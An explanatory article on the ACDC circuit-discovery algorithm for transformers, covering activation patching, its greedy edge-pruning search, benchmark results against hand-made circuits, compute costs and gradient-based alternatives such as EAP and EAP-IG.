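# Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC): how it works, what it costs and how far its results can be trusted

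## What was ACDC meant to automate, and how does it work?

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) is an algorithm that searches a trained neural network for the internal connections that produce a particular behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out what algorithms a network has learned by examining its parts.

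The networks here are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its main components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Each component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

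Researchers can draw a model as a computational graph. The components are nodes, and a directed edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the main test subject in this field, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Its graph has about 32,000 edges if you count each head's three inputs (query, key and value) separately.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that produces one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a large part of the full model's performance on a task. More than one subgraph may fit that definition.

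### Clean prompts, corrupted prompts and patching

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with "18", "19" or some larger two-digit number. Researchers call this the Greater-Than task. Every component of the model computes something on every prompt, so recording their activity does not show which ones matter for the task. To find out, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal signal during a run with its value from another run and measure how much the output changes.

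The method needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, which elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt, "The war lasted from 1501 to 15", is similar but lacks the feature under study, because nearly any two-digit ending is valid. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal signals, then runs it on the clean prompt while replacing one signal with the stored version. If the replaced signal carried the information "17", probability shifts towards endings such as "05" or "12". If it carried nothing relevant, the output doesn't change.

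Patching an edge is more precise than patching a node because it changes the sender's output for only one receiver. All the other receivers still get the clean value.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what the circuit can contain. Both prompts above describe a war that began in the 1500s and call for a two-digit number. A component that responds only to those shared facts has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and then which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between the two prompts finds the components that deal with the person but misses those that specify that the answer is a country.

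Resample ablation removes, or ablates, a signal by replacing it with a value from another prompt. Mean ablation uses the signal's average over a dataset instead, and zero ablation uses zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a component may never output it in ordinary use. An average can be just as unnatural. Critics of both methods argue that they push the model into states that no real text would produce. Conmy and colleagues noted that argument, but said they preferred resample ablation because more interpretability projects had used it. They repeated their experiments with zero ablation for comparison.

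### The workflow that ACDC took over

Before ACDC, people found circuits by hand. Hanna, Liu and Variengien did this for the task above in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), using a slightly longer template ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"). Their metric was the probability the model gives to years after the start year minus the probability it gives to the others. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 such prompts.

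They then patched the direct connection from each head and each MLP layer to the output, one at a time, using prompts with the start year changed to end in "01". The last four MLP layers and one attention head mattered most. An MLP layer cannot read from earlier tokens, so other components had to supply the start year. They patched the paths leading into those MLP layers and found a handful of attention heads in the middle of the network that did this. The resulting circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score when they fed corrupted input to everything outside it.

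They then translated the components' outputs into vocabulary tokens to learn what each part does. They found that the attention heads single out the start year and that two of the MLP layers raise the probability of exactly the years above it.

Conmy and colleagues saw the same procedure in several studies of this kind and wrote it down as three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how well the model performs it.
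2. Choose the graph. Nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or something finer, such as single neurons or a separate node for each token position.
3. Patch repeatedly, working back from the output, and remove as many nodes and edges as possible.

ACDC automates only the third step. A person still has to supply the prompts, their corrupted versions and the graph, and then explain what the remaining components do. On Greater-Than, for example, the algorithm can return a circuit that includes a late MLP layer, but discovering that this layer favours later years takes a separate analysis.

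The third step was worth automating because it took so much labour. Conmy and colleagues described manual inspection as a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. They thought automation might be necessary for circuit research to reach the large models then in use, but their own experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and some smaller transformers. In their impact statement, they cautioned that ACDC "isn't mature enough" for uses where a model's exact behaviour matters to society.

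ACDC's framing of circuit discovery may have remained influential longer than the algorithm itself. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), Atkinson argues that ACDC owes its reputation less to the algorithm than to the accompanying ideas that circuit discovery can be automated and that researchers can grade the automation against circuits they already know.

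### The algorithm, line by line

ACDC begins with the whole graph and deletes edges. It takes four inputs: the graph G, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. The letter H stands for whatever subgraph remains at a given moment. To evaluate H, the program runs the model on a clean prompt, but every edge outside H carries its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting probabilities with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

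D_KL(P || Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability under H, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. D_KL(G||H) denotes its average over all the prompts. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set H equal to G. Nothing is missing yet, so the divergence is zero.
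2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, which puts the output first and every node ahead of the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the next node v in that order, and go through the nodes w that send it an edge. By default, later layers come before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones.
4. Remove the edge from w to v temporarily. Call the result H_new.
5. Test whether D_KL(G||H_new) − D_KL(G||H) < τ.
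6. If so, the edge is unimportant: replace H with H_new, which makes the removal permanent. If not, leave H as it was, with the edge in place.
7. When no nodes remain, return H.

On Greater-Than, the search would start at the output node and test the edge from the last MLP layer. Replacing that edge's value with the one from the "1501" prompt shifts probability towards years below 17. If this raises the divergence by τ or more, the search keeps the edge. Replacing the value on an edge from an irrelevant head makes no difference, so the search removes that edge. It then moves back to the last MLP layer and tests the edges that enter it.

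Because ACDC works backward from the output, it has already determined which of a component's outgoing edges to keep by the time it reaches that component. If it kept none, nothing entering the component can affect the output, so ACDC removes all its incoming edges too.

The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that each test takes place on the circuit left by earlier removals, so later decisions depend on earlier ones. Each test also needs its own run of the model, which makes the method slow on large graphs.

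ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it would increase the divergence by at least the threshold τ. A higher τ removes more edges, so the circuit is smaller and usually matches the full model less closely. The test in line 5 limits the increase from each removal separately, so if ACDC removes N edges, the final divergence is only guaranteed to be below N × τ, and N can be in the thousands.

The final divergence can be much larger than the threshold τ. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python documentation and has 1,377 edges in its graph. With τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the final divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. With τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges and the divergence rose to 1.2.

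No single value of the threshold τ is correct. In 2026, Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on each model with eleven values between 0.01 and 0.000001. They ruled out any value if another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model, then chose from the rest. Moving to the next value up or down from their choice changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two or three.

### Why KL divergence

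Several earlier studies had used logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a typical prompt introduces John and Mary and then ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "John", so the logit difference is the score for "John" minus the score for "Mary".

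Conmy and colleagues tried logit difference in ACDC but preferred KL divergence, partly for convenience, since it works for any next-token prediction and needs no designated wrong answer. The more serious problem with logit difference was that a search can push it past the full model's value. If a head lowers the score for "John", removing that head raises the logit difference. The algorithm counts this as an improvement, so the search can end with a circuit that performs the task better than the model it is supposed to describe.

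Requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference did not solve this. In one run of an early version, the subgraph's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, so it could be above or below the model's. ACDC would then keep or discard the same component depending on which side it was on. KL divergence avoids this problem because it increases when the subgraph departs from the full model in either direction.

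*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit difference, partly because it can detect components that hurt performance. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because Zhang and Nanda patched components individually and looked at the sign of each effect, so they could identify a harmful head by its negative effect. ACDC only checks whether removing an edge worsens the metric by more than a threshold, so with logit difference it removes harmful edges as well as useless ones. On IOI, ACDC never found the heads that work against the right answer when it used logit difference, and it found them only at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence.

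Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence, which they called the "least flawed" metric they had tried, except on the Python documentation task.

### Redundant inputs and the order of the search

A greedy search has trouble with redundancy, and a very small example is enough to show it. Let a network compute

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, this is an OR gate: the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Conmy and colleagues built it as a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads supply x and y, both equal to 1. Use zero ablation, take the change in output as the metric, and let τ be any positive number up to 1. ACDC then proceeds like this:

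| Step | x | y | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | |
| Remove x | 0 | 1 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | No change, so prune x |
| Remove y as well | 0 | 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | Output falls by 1, so keep y |

The returned circuit contains only y, so it omits half of the mechanism even though it reproduces the output perfectly on this input. A method that tests each input while leaving the other intact misses both, because removing either one alone has no effect. A gradient-based baseline in the same experiment recovered neither head.

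Conmy and colleagues remarked that easy fixes exist, but gave priority to explaining real language models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later developed a fix in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which patches in both directions. The reverse test starts with the OR gate in its corrupted state, x = y = 0, where the output is 0. Restoring either input alone brings the output to 1, so the test identifies both as important. At an AND gate, which needs both inputs, the reverse test misses them because restoring only one leaves the output at 0, whereas ordinary ACDC finds both. Their version of ACDC therefore adds the two effects together before comparing them with τ.

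On GPT-2 Small, deleting the circuits this version found hurt the model's performance more than deleting ordinary ACDC circuits of the same size. Both kinds of circuit matched the full model about equally well. The redundancy also appeared outside toy examples, on the IOI task, where the OR gates mostly joined heads that earlier research had assigned the same function.

Which input ACDC keeps at an OR gate depends only on the order of the search. Had ACDC visited y first, it would have pruned y and kept x. Conmy and colleagues found that order mattered in a real model too, on the induction task, where a model must continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token is "ley"). They got better results by visiting each layer's heads in increasing numerical order, the reverse of their default.

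The numbers assigned to heads within a layer are arbitrary. These heads work in parallel, so renumbering them leaves the model's computation unchanged. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured how much the order affects ACDC's results by shuffling the heads within each layer and rerunning ACDC on IOI at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges and got about 91% of the prompts right. Only 174 edges, about half the size of a typical circuit, appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. A single run of ACDC doesn't show which edges would appear regardless of the order.

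## How well did ACDC recover circuits that people had already found?

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks with known circuits. Three of them, IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, came from earlier research on language models. In Docstring, a small transformer predicts the next argument in a half-written description of a Python function's arguments, given the function's full argument list. The other two tasks came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The tracr-xproportion model computes what share of the symbols so far are "x", and tracr-reverse reverses a list.

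The researchers treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which ACDC sorts the edges of the model's graph into those inside and those outside the known circuit for each task. The true positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Each threshold τ gives one pair of rates, and plotting the pairs for many thresholds gives a curve. The score is the area under this curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect recovery, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

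Conmy and colleagues joined the points pessimistically, as if a method always added false positives before true ones. Suppose a method finds a fifth of the reference circuit with no false positives, but finds no more of it until it keeps the whole graph. It scores 0.2, even though every edge it found before that was correct. So a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method tends to pick wrong edges over right ones.

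Turning the published circuits into lists of edges took some judgement. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had described the IOI circuit as 26 attention heads in several groups, with arrows between the groups. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added the MLP layers, which made 1,041 edges. Their reference circuit for Greater-Than has 262 edges. Including every early input to the middle attention heads would have more than doubled that number, so they compromised by including only the early MLP layers.

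The ACDC paper adapted two older methods for comparison. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

### Two results at chosen thresholds

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the reference circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But the reference circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three quarters of them.

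On IOI, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads, all in the 26-head reference circuit. Conmy and colleagues reported that these nine were enough to perform the task. The run used KL divergence, a threshold of τ = 0.0575 and 50 prompts built from a single sentence template.

Neither circuit contained a false positive, but each came from one threshold among many. Someone studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit for choosing a good threshold.

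ACDC's measured recovery also depends on how researchers extract a circuit from its output. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reran several methods on IOI and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 well-established heads. ACDC recovered two of them (13%), while three faster gradient-based methods recovered nine or ten. Seth and colleagues attributed ACDC's result to their own protocol rather than to the search itself, because the protocol forces ACDC's variable number of edges into a fixed number of components.

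### Scores across all thresholds

The full sweeps gave a much less consistent picture. These are ACDC's AUCs for edges under each combination of metric and ablation:

| Task | KL, resample | Task metric, resample | KL, zero | Task metric, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
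| tracr-xproportion | n/a | 0.679 | n/a | 1.000 |
| tracr-reverse | n/a | 0.200 | n/a | 1.000 |

The task metric is logit difference for IOI and Docstring, and probability difference for Greater-Than. The Tracr models don't output probabilities, so their metric is the distance between the model's output and the circuit's.

With KL divergence and resample ablation, ACDC beat both rival methods, SP and HISP, on all three language tasks. On IOI, for example, it scored 0.869, against 0.823 for SP and 0.789 for HISP. When the task metric replaced KL divergence, ACDC lost to at least one rival on two of the three tasks. Its score fell to 0.461 on Greater-Than, where SP scored 0.812, and to 0.589 on IOI, where HISP scored 0.836. Syed, Rager and Conmy later reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that a faster method beat ACDC on two of the three language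 tasks.

The paper's most prominent result, the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit, came from a run at τ = 0.01585 that used probability difference, the metric that scored an AUC of 0.461 over the full sweep. The result is compatible with that score because a circuit that contains a quarter of the reference edges and no false positives guarantees an AUC of only about 0.26. The rest depends on the results at other thresholds.

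ACDC's results on the Tracr tasks depended even more on the settings. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. With resample ablation, it scored 0.200 on tracr-reverse and 0.679 on the other task. The paper's main text lists tracr-reverse among the tasks on which ACDC did best, but in its results table HISP scored higher there under resample ablation, at 0.577.

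Resample ablation misses any signal that the original and corrupted runs share. Conmy and colleagues therefore had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs to the Tracr models, because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. Switching to zero ablation is not a general solution, since it lowered ACDC's IOI score from 0.869 to 0.539. The researchers acknowledged that ACDC "is not robust" and fails in some settings.

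### Heads that work against the right answer

Some heads in the IOI circuit lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they help the model "hedge", which would limit its losses when it is wrong. GPT-2 Small has two, known by their layer and head numbers as 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that both lower the score of a token that the model is already predicting. Once 10.7 has done this, 11.10 has less to suppress, so if a researcher removes 10.7, 11.10 often suppresses the token in its place.

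The nine-head circuit contains neither of the two negative heads, because ACDC finds them only with KL divergence and a very low threshold. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included connections between the negative heads, but also many heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

Anyone using ACDC on this task has to choose between a small circuit that omits known parts and a larger one that includes unexplained parts. Conmy and colleagues considered the extra heads extraneous, but the model may use some of them, in which case the reference circuit is incomplete.

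### Errors in the reference circuits

Conmy and colleagues thought the hand-made circuits in their own test probably included unnecessary edges and left out more important ones, which limited what anyone could conclude from the scores. The IOI reference circuit, for instance, has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

The problem is clearest on Docstring, where ACDC earned its highest score on a language task. The reference comes from Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, who said that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. They had tested a set of eight heads with all the connections between them. They had also suggested which connections mattered most, but had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues built that second version, with 37 edges,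 and used it as the reference. They then compared both versions with circuits from ACDC:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Hand-made, eight heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-made, chosen edges (the reference) | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
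| ACDC, KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The reference circuit's negative logit difference means that, on average, it scores a wrong argument above the right one, so it fails at the task when it runs alone. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 measures agreement with that circuit. The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely resembles the reference and performs about as badly.

ACDC's larger circuits were better than the hand-made ones. The 98-edge circuit did better than the eight-head version on both measures, with about a fifth of the edges. ACDC also kept head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added after their original eight to improve performance. Two of those eight heads turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts.

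*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the IOI reference is incomplete. GPT-2 Small gets fewer than 1% of the prompts wrong. The hand-made circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the prompts that the model got right but reproduced only 14.2% of its errors. On the other prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right name.

The researchers then restored selected omitted heads at selected positions in the sentence. The share of errors reproduced rose to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have supplied for the word "snack", the circuit returned to the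 right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

An algorithm can therefore score lower on the 2023 test for keeping a head that the model does use. But ACDC's extra heads were not necessarily the right ones. In another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a 402-edge ACDC circuit reproduced 11.8% of the model's errors, slightly fewer than the hand-made circuit's 15.2%.

A task may have more than one correct circuit. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five language models and found circuits with different edges that did the same job. An edge outside the reference circuit could therefore belong to another circuit that works equally well. Researchers still use the hand-made IOI circuit as a reference. *S^3martCirc* (2026), which introduces a newer discovery method, treats it as ground truth and compares methods by how many of the circuit's nodes they recover.

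### Tests without a hand-made reference

Conmy and colleagues also ran two checks that don't rely on earlier circuits, both using a small model on the induction task. In the first, they compared the size of each method's circuits with the circuits' KL divergence from the full model. ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits with more than about 20 edges.

The other check tested whether a method would find a circuit where none existed. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the query, key and value weights within each layer, which destroyed the model's ability to do the task but kept its internal signals at about their usual size. They then ran each method on the scrambled model and measured how closely the resulting circuits could match the original model's output. All the methods came much closer with the intact model. SP and HISP still made some progress on the scrambled model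 with zero ablation, and SP made a smaller amount with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this to suggest that SP and HISP were somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

A more direct solution is to build models that have known circuits but resemble ordinary trained models. Tracr's models don't resemble them, since most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow a chosen algorithm. During training they swapped internal values between runs and penalised the model if its output did not change as the algorithm's would. They also required the output to stay the same when they swapped values outside the intended circuit.

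On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered edges clearly better than SP (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas the two had performed similarly in the 2023 results. ACDC may have had an advantage because the models' gradients were very small and SP depends on gradients. However, one gradient-based method matched ACDC. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports a rerun on 16 models of this kind. ACDC had the highest median AUC of any method, 0.979, when the curve covered every threshold. When the researchers built the curves from ten fixed circuit sizes instead, at least three methods scored higher than ACDC.

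ACDC can score a very high AUC and still make many mistakes. In the same rerun, the true circuit typically made up about 6% of a model's edges. When ACDC could keep no more edges than the true circuit had, it found a median of 56% of the correct ones. The AUC can still be high because the false positive rate is a share of all the edges outside the circuit, which are very numerous. In the IOI graph, a false positive rate of 5% would mean about 1,600 wrong edges, more than the entire reference circuit contains.

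## What does ACDC cost, and do faster gradient estimates do better?

ACDC needs at least one patched run of the model for every edge it tests. Nearly every component sends an edge to every later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 156 components and about 32,000 edges. GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family, has eight times as many components, and *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 2,235,025 edges in it, nearly 70 times as many. Each run also takes longer, since GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters. A full search would therefore need roughly 800 times as much computation as on GPT-2 Small. The number of runs grows quadratically with the number of nodes, not "exponentially" as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* states.

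Conmy and colleagues needed 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, to find their nine-head IOI circuit. They simplified the graph for that run by not splitting each head into its query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. They doubted that circuits this large would matter much in practice, but most of the points on their curves came from these runs.

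ACDC's running time also limited how detailed the search could be. On Docstring, one attention head does two jobs at different token positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had separated the two by hand, but Conmy and colleagues did not give each token position its own node, because the long prompts would have made the search much slower. Their version of ACDC could find the head but not tell its two jobs apart.

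Wu and Barez wanted to explain a model's answer to a single prompt, which would mean a new search for every prompt. They dropped ACDC because it was too slow for this. It took about five hours on an A100 to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while two gradient-based methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a variant called EAP-IG, each took less than 10 seconds.

Better software can make ACDC faster, but it still has to patch every edge in turn. The AutoCircuit library, released with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), ran ACDC much faster than the official code on a tiny two-layer model.

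### One backward pass for every edge

EAP replaces the patching experiments with an estimate. Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e be the signal on one edge. Patching changes e from its clean value, e_clean, to its corrupted value, e_corr. The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes when e moves slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way from e_clean to e_corr, then

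L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken at e_clean. The last term is the edge's score, an estimate of how much patching it would change the metric. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already proposed this approximation, called attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to every edge in the graph:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every component's output.
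2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the outputs again and compute L.
3. Run one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. This gives the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.
5. Average the scores over all the prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the largest absolute values.

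One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the signals on its incoming edges. A small change in that sum has the same effect on L whichever edge it came from, so all the edges into a component share one gradient. Scoring the whole graph therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges it has. EAP also ranks all the edges at once, so a researcher can use the same ranking to select circuits of any size, whereas ACDC needs a new search for each threshold τ.

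EAP uses almost the same formula as HISP, one of the two methods that ACDC beat in 2023, but it scores the edges between components rather than whole components.

EAP cannot use KL divergence, ACDC's preferred metric, because it takes the gradient on the clean, unpatched run. The divergence there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy used logit difference or probability difference instead.

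### When the estimate is wrong

The rate of change usually does vary between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose that the metric depends on one edge as follows:

L(e) = 0.8e − 0.4e²

The clean value of e is 0 and the corrupted value is 1. Patching the edge changes L from 0 to 0.4, so the true effect is 0.4. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.8e, which equals 0.8 at the clean value. EAP multiplies this by the change in e, which is 1, so its estimate is 0.8, twice the true effect.

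Averaging the gradient over several points gives a better estimate. At e = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the gradients are 0.8, 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16, and their average is 0.48, much closer to 0.4.

EAP can also give an edge a score near zero even though patching it has a large effect. This happens when L is flat near the clean value but changes further from it.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

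Syed, Rager and Conmy compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than by measuring how well each method's results matched the hand-made circuits. They ran ACDC both with KL divergence and with each task's own metric. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks and the highest average across all three, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest AUC on the third task. The researchers, including Conmy, ACDC's first author, concluded that EAP was the better method because it recovered circuits about as well with a small fraction of the compute.

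They then checked whether EAP had succeeded because its estimates were accurate. They used Docstring because patching every edge individually in GPT-2 Small took too much compute. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. When the researchers gradually moved the worst-estimated edges from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric's curve flattened out, as in the example above.

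"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" recommends running edge attribution patching (EAP) first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. EAP quickly removes most of the graph, which leaves the slower ACDC for the edges where its accuracy matters. The combination did better than EAP alone on Docstring, the only task on which it was tried.

### Why a poor estimate can still rank edges well

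EAP only needs to put the edges in roughly the right order. If it doubled every effect, the R² computed directly between its estimates and the true values would fall, but the top k edges would be the same. Most edges have almost no effect on any one task, so a rough estimate can separate them from the few that matter. On IOI, only six edges from outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

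Estimation errors matter most near the cut-off. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on IOI. Attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. It underestimated the other head's effect by a factor of 4.4, which moved that head from 7th place to 27th and so out of the circuit.

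Accuracy across the whole ranking may not matter much, since the order of thousands of irrelevant edges doesn't affect the circuit. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to exact patching's than was the ranking from EAP-IG, their improved version of EAP. EAP-IG matched exact patching better only among roughly the top 50 edges, yet it often produced circuits that worked better.

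### EAP-IG

EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Words cannot be blended, but a model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these can. If x_clean and x_corr are the embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, taken at the inputs x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr) for k = 1, …, m

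With m = 5, the inputs lie 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The worked example above averages over the same five positions, but it moves a single edge directly, whereas EAP-IG moves the whole input. EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. It can also use KL divergence, because a blended input gives a different output from the clean prompt, so the gradient is no longer zero.

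Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 means it performs no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. When both methods used the same task metric, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

The largest gaps were on two tasks that earlier circuit studies had not used as standard tests. In subject–verb agreement, the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, and many of their heads had no incoming edges. In the hypernymy task, the model must name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence matched the full model, while EAP was only halfway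 to matching it.

EAP-IG did worse than exact patching on IOI with logit difference, where both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's elaborate averaging may also be unnecessary, because using only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues did not run ACDC. Their exact method patched each edge separately in an otherwise intact model, and they noted that ACDC might find better circuits than this method.

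### A circuit can match the reference and still fail

Hanna and colleagues also found the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%.

Overlap counts every node or edge equally, but a circuit can depend entirely on one of them. Among the subject–verb circuits with about 250 edges, EAP's overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it performed far worse, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

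Overlap also gives a single number for a pair of circuits, even when one performs the other's task much better than the reverse. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (the number of shared nodes divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on hypernymy.

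Miller and colleagues add that overlap with a reference circuit can mislead when that circuit is based on a different kind of ablation from the one the method uses. In the tracr-xproportion model, one edge carries only position information, so it belongs in the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. A method that uses resample ablation could therefore lose points for omitting this edge if the reference circuit is based on zero ablation.

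These results weaken the 2023 case for EAP. Syed, Rager and Conmy showed that EAP's circuits resembled the hand-made ones about as closely as ACDC's did, but they didn't show that EAP's circuits could perform the tasks. The same objection applies to ACDC's AUC scores, which also measure only resemblance to the hand-made circuits.

### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, describes another method, edge pruning, which gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's while removing a chosen share of the edges. Subnetwork Probing learns masks in a similar way, but for components instead of edges.

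Because its masks change together, edge pruning can detect edges that matter only in combination. EAP, by contrast, scores each edge as if all the others were intact. But edge pruning requires a training run for every circuit.

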